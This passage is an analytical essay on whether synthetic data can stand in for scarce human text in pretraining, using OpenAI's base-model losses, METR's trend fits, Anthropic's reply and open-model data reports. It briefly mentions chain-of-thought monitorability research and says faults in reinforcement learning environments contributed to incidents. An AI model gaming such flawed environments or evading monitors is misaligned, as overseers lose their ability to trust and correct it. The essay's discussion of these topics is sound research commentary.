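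The experiments by Akter and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, and they favour synthetic data. But results at that scale can reverse in larger training runs. Microsoft AI compared two mixtures of human text, one with more science and one with more code. Among small models, those trained on the science-heavy mixture predicted scientific text better. Among models that used 23 billion parameters per token and trained on 20 trillion tokens, the one trained on the code-heavy mixture pulled ahead midway through training. The company suspects the cause was two good but repetitive scientific sources, which made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other. Synthetic reasoning data could have the same weakness if it came from too few problems or generators.

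The human-only approach will also probably run short of mathematics before general text. Microsoft AI used only about half of its general web text, but repeated its 300 billion tokens of high-quality mathematics more than five times on average. Under its limit of eight repetitions for any dataset, a training run with the same mixture and no new mathematical text could be at most about 1.5 times as long. Developers can also check synthetic replacements more easily in mathematics than in any other subject.

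## What frontier models show so far

If a shortage of text were already holding frontier models back, gains from pretraining should have shrunk from about 2024, unless developers had found a substitute. Reports at the time suggested that the gains were shrinking. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements of their base models that outsiders can use to check those reports.

### The reported slowdown of 2024 and 2025

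Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) describes reports that larger pretraining runs had disappointing results or were hard to carry out. The explanation in most of these reports was a shortage of good text. xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had the largest known pretraining runs as of May 2025, did not seem much better than models trained with far less compute.

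Low returns from further pretraining, even with enough text of reasonable quality, could also explain the public evidence. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to GPT-4.5. Redwood Research considered it substantially better than OpenAI's other models in many respects, but thought it had probably not been through effective reinforcement learning.

The most direct sign of a text shortage would be loss falling less than scaling laws predict. But pretraining progress can also seem to slow because a developer adds compute more slowly, or because users notice less benefit from the same reduction in loss.

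Overall progress sped up during this period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR, began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* calls it ironic that the faster trend began just as people were saying pretraining had hit a wall.

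The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found it in three of four measures. The exception, WeirdML V2, allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on. This suggests that the acceleration came largely from post-training. If so, pretraining could have stalled while the finished models kept improving.

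### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI's figures support that account. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's base models going back to GPT-3.5. He argues that modern AI methods mostly draw on intelligence that comes from training a good compressor on a very large corpus. A good predictor is also a good compressor because it can encode the tokens it expects in very few bits.

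The figures are log-perplexities, another name for the loss. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The model predicts each token of a test text, and the tester averages the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. A token to which the model gave a 50% chance contributes 0.69, and one with a 10% chance contributes 2.30. OpenAI's test text was a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

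The table also gives perplexity, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would make the next token as hard to predict. Capability scores come from an internal Anthropic index that combines results from many tests. The losses for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the last row come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other losses and the scores come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from a Japanese news site.

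| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |
| A model with results in mathematics that OpenAI calls groundbreaking | 0.76 | 2.14 | – |

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 had a loss similar to GPT-4's, despite being released almost three years later. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2, and an internal model has an even lower loss. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

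The reports of a slowdown were therefore right about OpenAI's pretraining but may have been wrong about the cause. GPT-4.5 was larger than models released around the same time and reached a lower loss, so OpenAI could still improve prediction with a bigger run. If good text had permanently run out in 2024, the much larger fall in loss in 2026 would also be hard to explain without a substitute for that text or a much better way of using it.

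### The acceleration of 2026

In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. They left the internal model out of the fit. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4o's loss to 0.76 would take about six and a half years at the earlier rate and 11 months at the later one.

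The ratio of 7.1 is less certain than it looks. At least seven of the models came before the break, so the later line depends on six or fewer. The earlier line averages over uneven progress. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone lowered the loss by 0.08, as much as that line falls in more than three and a half years.

A change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, may also have distorted the early part of the series. GPT-4o used a different tokenizer from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for this. The loss is an average per token, so if the new tokenizer encoded the same code in 10% fewer tokens, GPT-4's 0.91 would be equivalent to about 1.01. GPT-4o would then have improved on GPT-4 by about 0.1, and the apparent stall between them would not be real. The tokenizer change could not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed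 tokenizers again. Ord suspects that the shape of the whole graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data.

If the acceleration is real, ordinary delays may explain it. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong writer gw criticises METR for leaving out this explanation. OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years, according to an article by Kourabi and Patel that gw cites. Around March 2026, the company finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then, OpenAI also had more computing power than its earlier pretraining runs had used. Once it had fixed its pretraining problems, it could apply the accumulated research and make several larger runs in quick succession.

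The timing fits this account, since gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, and outside estimates put a company's largest training runs at three to four months. gw does not claim that the account is certainly true, but argues that it should be accepted unless another explanation is better.

Failed training runs would explain why the loss stopped falling in 2023 even if there was no shortage of text. But this does not rule out a role for synthetic data in 2026. Two years of research could have produced better ways of generating text, and larger runs would have needed either more text or more passes over the old text.

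AI systems may also have sped up the research itself. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company meets it when AI has plausibly made the company's progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's public report on the company, Cotra thinks it already has.

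Another LessWrong writer disputes this reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, pointing out that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once on Epoch AI's index, by about a factor of two. OpenAI did so in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.

That would explain an increase in capabilities but not the lower loss of OpenAI's base models, because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. Reinforcement learning could lower the next base model's loss if the developer pretrained that model on text or code generated by the improved one. OpenAI's series cannot show whether this happened.

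### What the loss leaves out

Pachocki published the figures partly to propose that AI companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but considers it an inadequate basis for a limit.

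*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, sets out Kaplan's objections to using loss to limit AI development. Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Developers could also change their training to make the loss worse without making the model less capable. And a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour.

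The objection about reinforcement learning matters most for the data question. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index with almost the same loss, and 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 even though GPT-4.5 predicted the test code better. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

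The rise from 127 to 149 is good evidence that one kind of synthetic data has improved frontier models, because reinforcement learning trains a model largely on its own attempts. The rise does not show whether generated text can replace human text in pretraining. Some of the gain also came from the extra computation that reasoning models do before they answer.

Anthropic replied by publishing its own loss curve, which also falls over time, from Claude 1 to recent internal models including Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

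Another limitation is that the test text is code, which is among the easiest kinds of human text to replace. Programs follow strict rules, and developers can run generated programs to check that they work. A falling loss on code is therefore weak evidence that synthetic data can replace human text on local history, on specialist trades or in smaller languages, where text is scarcer and nobody can check generated documents automatically.

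In Roberts and colleagues' largest experiment, rewrites made the model much better at predicting code but hardly changed its accuracy on general questions. If OpenAI added a lot of synthetic code to its corpus, its results could likewise improve much more on code than on general questions.

The source of the test code could also matter. If earlier OpenAI models wrote part of it, later models trained on those models' output would predict it more accurately, even if their general ability had not improved. A test set written entirely before 2022 would avoid this problem, but more of it, or of copies of it, might have been in the training data.

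Some evidence suggests that the loss reflects more than skill at code. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI study that Pachocki co-wrote, found that base models with lower perplexity were better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. These models have learned to do more of the work internally, which should help in other subjects too.

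### What developers disclose

Developers of open models, which anyone can download, often publish technical reports that describe their training data. Their policies on synthetic text vary. In 2026, Microsoft AI pretrained MAI-Thinking-1 without any, while NVIDIA used some for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 (2025), a model with about a trillion parameters, partly on rewritten documents. It had a language model restate factual documents in different styles and perspectives, and turned mathematical documents into something like study notes. On an early version of the model, Moonshot compared three ways of using the same factual text by measuring accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

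| Training text | Passes | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rewrite of each document | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten rewrites of each document | 1 | 28.9% |

Most of the benefit came from the first rewrite. When Moonshot extended the method to larger collections, it rewrote each at most twice. The experiment supports the idea that varied wording helps a model learn facts, but it provides little evidence about reasoning or about facts that appear in no source document.

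Microsoft relied on synthetic text much more heavily in phi-4 (2024), a model with 14 billion parameters trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Synthetic documents made up 40% of the training mixture and rewritten web pages another 15%. Phi-4 beat its teacher model, GPT-4o, on the science test GPQA and the mathematics test MATH. A model can therefore surpass its teacher in subjects the developer focuses on.

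phi-4's developers also found a clear cost. They trained 13-billion-parameter models without ordinary web pages and compared them with an earlier model, phi-3. A model trained only on synthetic text did better in mathematics and programming but scored 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Adding rewritten web pages reduced the deficit to 7.7 points. Synthetic text written from scratch had evidently failed to cover many of the facts on the web, and rewrites recovered about half of the loss.

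NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC (2024) is a public corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion, or 30%, are synthetic. A 12-billion-parameter model from Mistral AI rewrote low-quality pages in clearer prose and turned good ones into questions, summaries and lists of facts. Any well-funded developer, including those that publish nothing about their data, could therefore produce synthetic text on this scale.

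The developers of the strongest closed models disclose much less. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025), which reports the model's safety tests, lists public web data, data from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 (2025) also lists data that the company generated internally. Neither card gives amounts or the share of the data that models wrote. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra reports results on dozens of tests but does not describe the training data.

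Some use of synthetic data is nevertheless public. The OpenAI study of monitoring lists model-generated data among the factors that shape a model's behaviour, alongside pretraining, architecture and reinforcement learning. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faults in some of them contributed to recent incidents. Patel and Han write that synthetic data is "obviously being widely used at the labs". Wide use shows that developers expect synthetic data to help, but not how much human text it replaces.

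### Why the cause is hard to isolate

OpenAI changed several things at once during the period when its loss fell. It had more compute and two years of research to apply, and it may also have changed the architecture. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes each token through some of the same layers several times. This adds computation per token without adding parameters, which could lower the loss on the same text.

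Better selection of human text could have the same effect, and AI may have made such selection easier. Patel and Han relay researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements to training corpora are the kind automated researchers could find by experiment. A program could assemble many corpora, train a small model on each and keep the best. It could test recipes for synthetic text the same way, so faster research, better selection and more synthetic data may all have contributed to the same improvement.

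Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of time. If the later models fell on the same curve as the earlier ones, extra compute would explain the acceleration. If they fell below it, training had become more efficient, but the graph would not show whether the cause was a new architecture, better text or synthetic data.

Practice with verifiers should help most in subjects where a program can check the work, so comparing subjects offers another clue. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's previous leading model, using scores from the launch announcement.

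| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science, scientific computing | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| SRE-Bench, reverse engineering of software | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| DeepSWE, software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| HealthBench Professional, medical questions | 60.5% | 63.4% |
| Internal design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% |
| LifeSciBench, life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |

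The largest gains are in technical subjects where answers are fairly easy to check, while the medical, design and life science scores hardly moved. But the software engineering score also barely changed, and points on different tests are not equivalent. A better base model might also help most with long technical problems, so the pattern is only weak evidence that verified practice caused the gains.

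At least some of the improvement does not come from having seen the answers. OpenAI worried that training on published software vulnerabilities might have inflated scores on its security tests, so it built a new test from vulnerabilities disclosed in the previous three months. On that test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% and Astra scored 39.0%.

People who train models disagree about what comes next. Raschka thinks pretraining never reached a plateau and expects further gains from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. Sutton still regards the industry's reliance on synthetic data as a mistake.

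In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel asked three other researchers for the most likely technical reason if superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, thinks reinforcement learning already produces skills that extend beyond the training tasks. He considers it possible but unlikely that models will master everything people put into an environment and still fall short in the real world. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, suggests that weaker judgement or an inability to check its own work well enough might continue to hold back each new model, though he finds it hard to predict for how long. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, is unsure how far transformers trained with reinforcement learning fall short of the best learner that could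 run on a chip.
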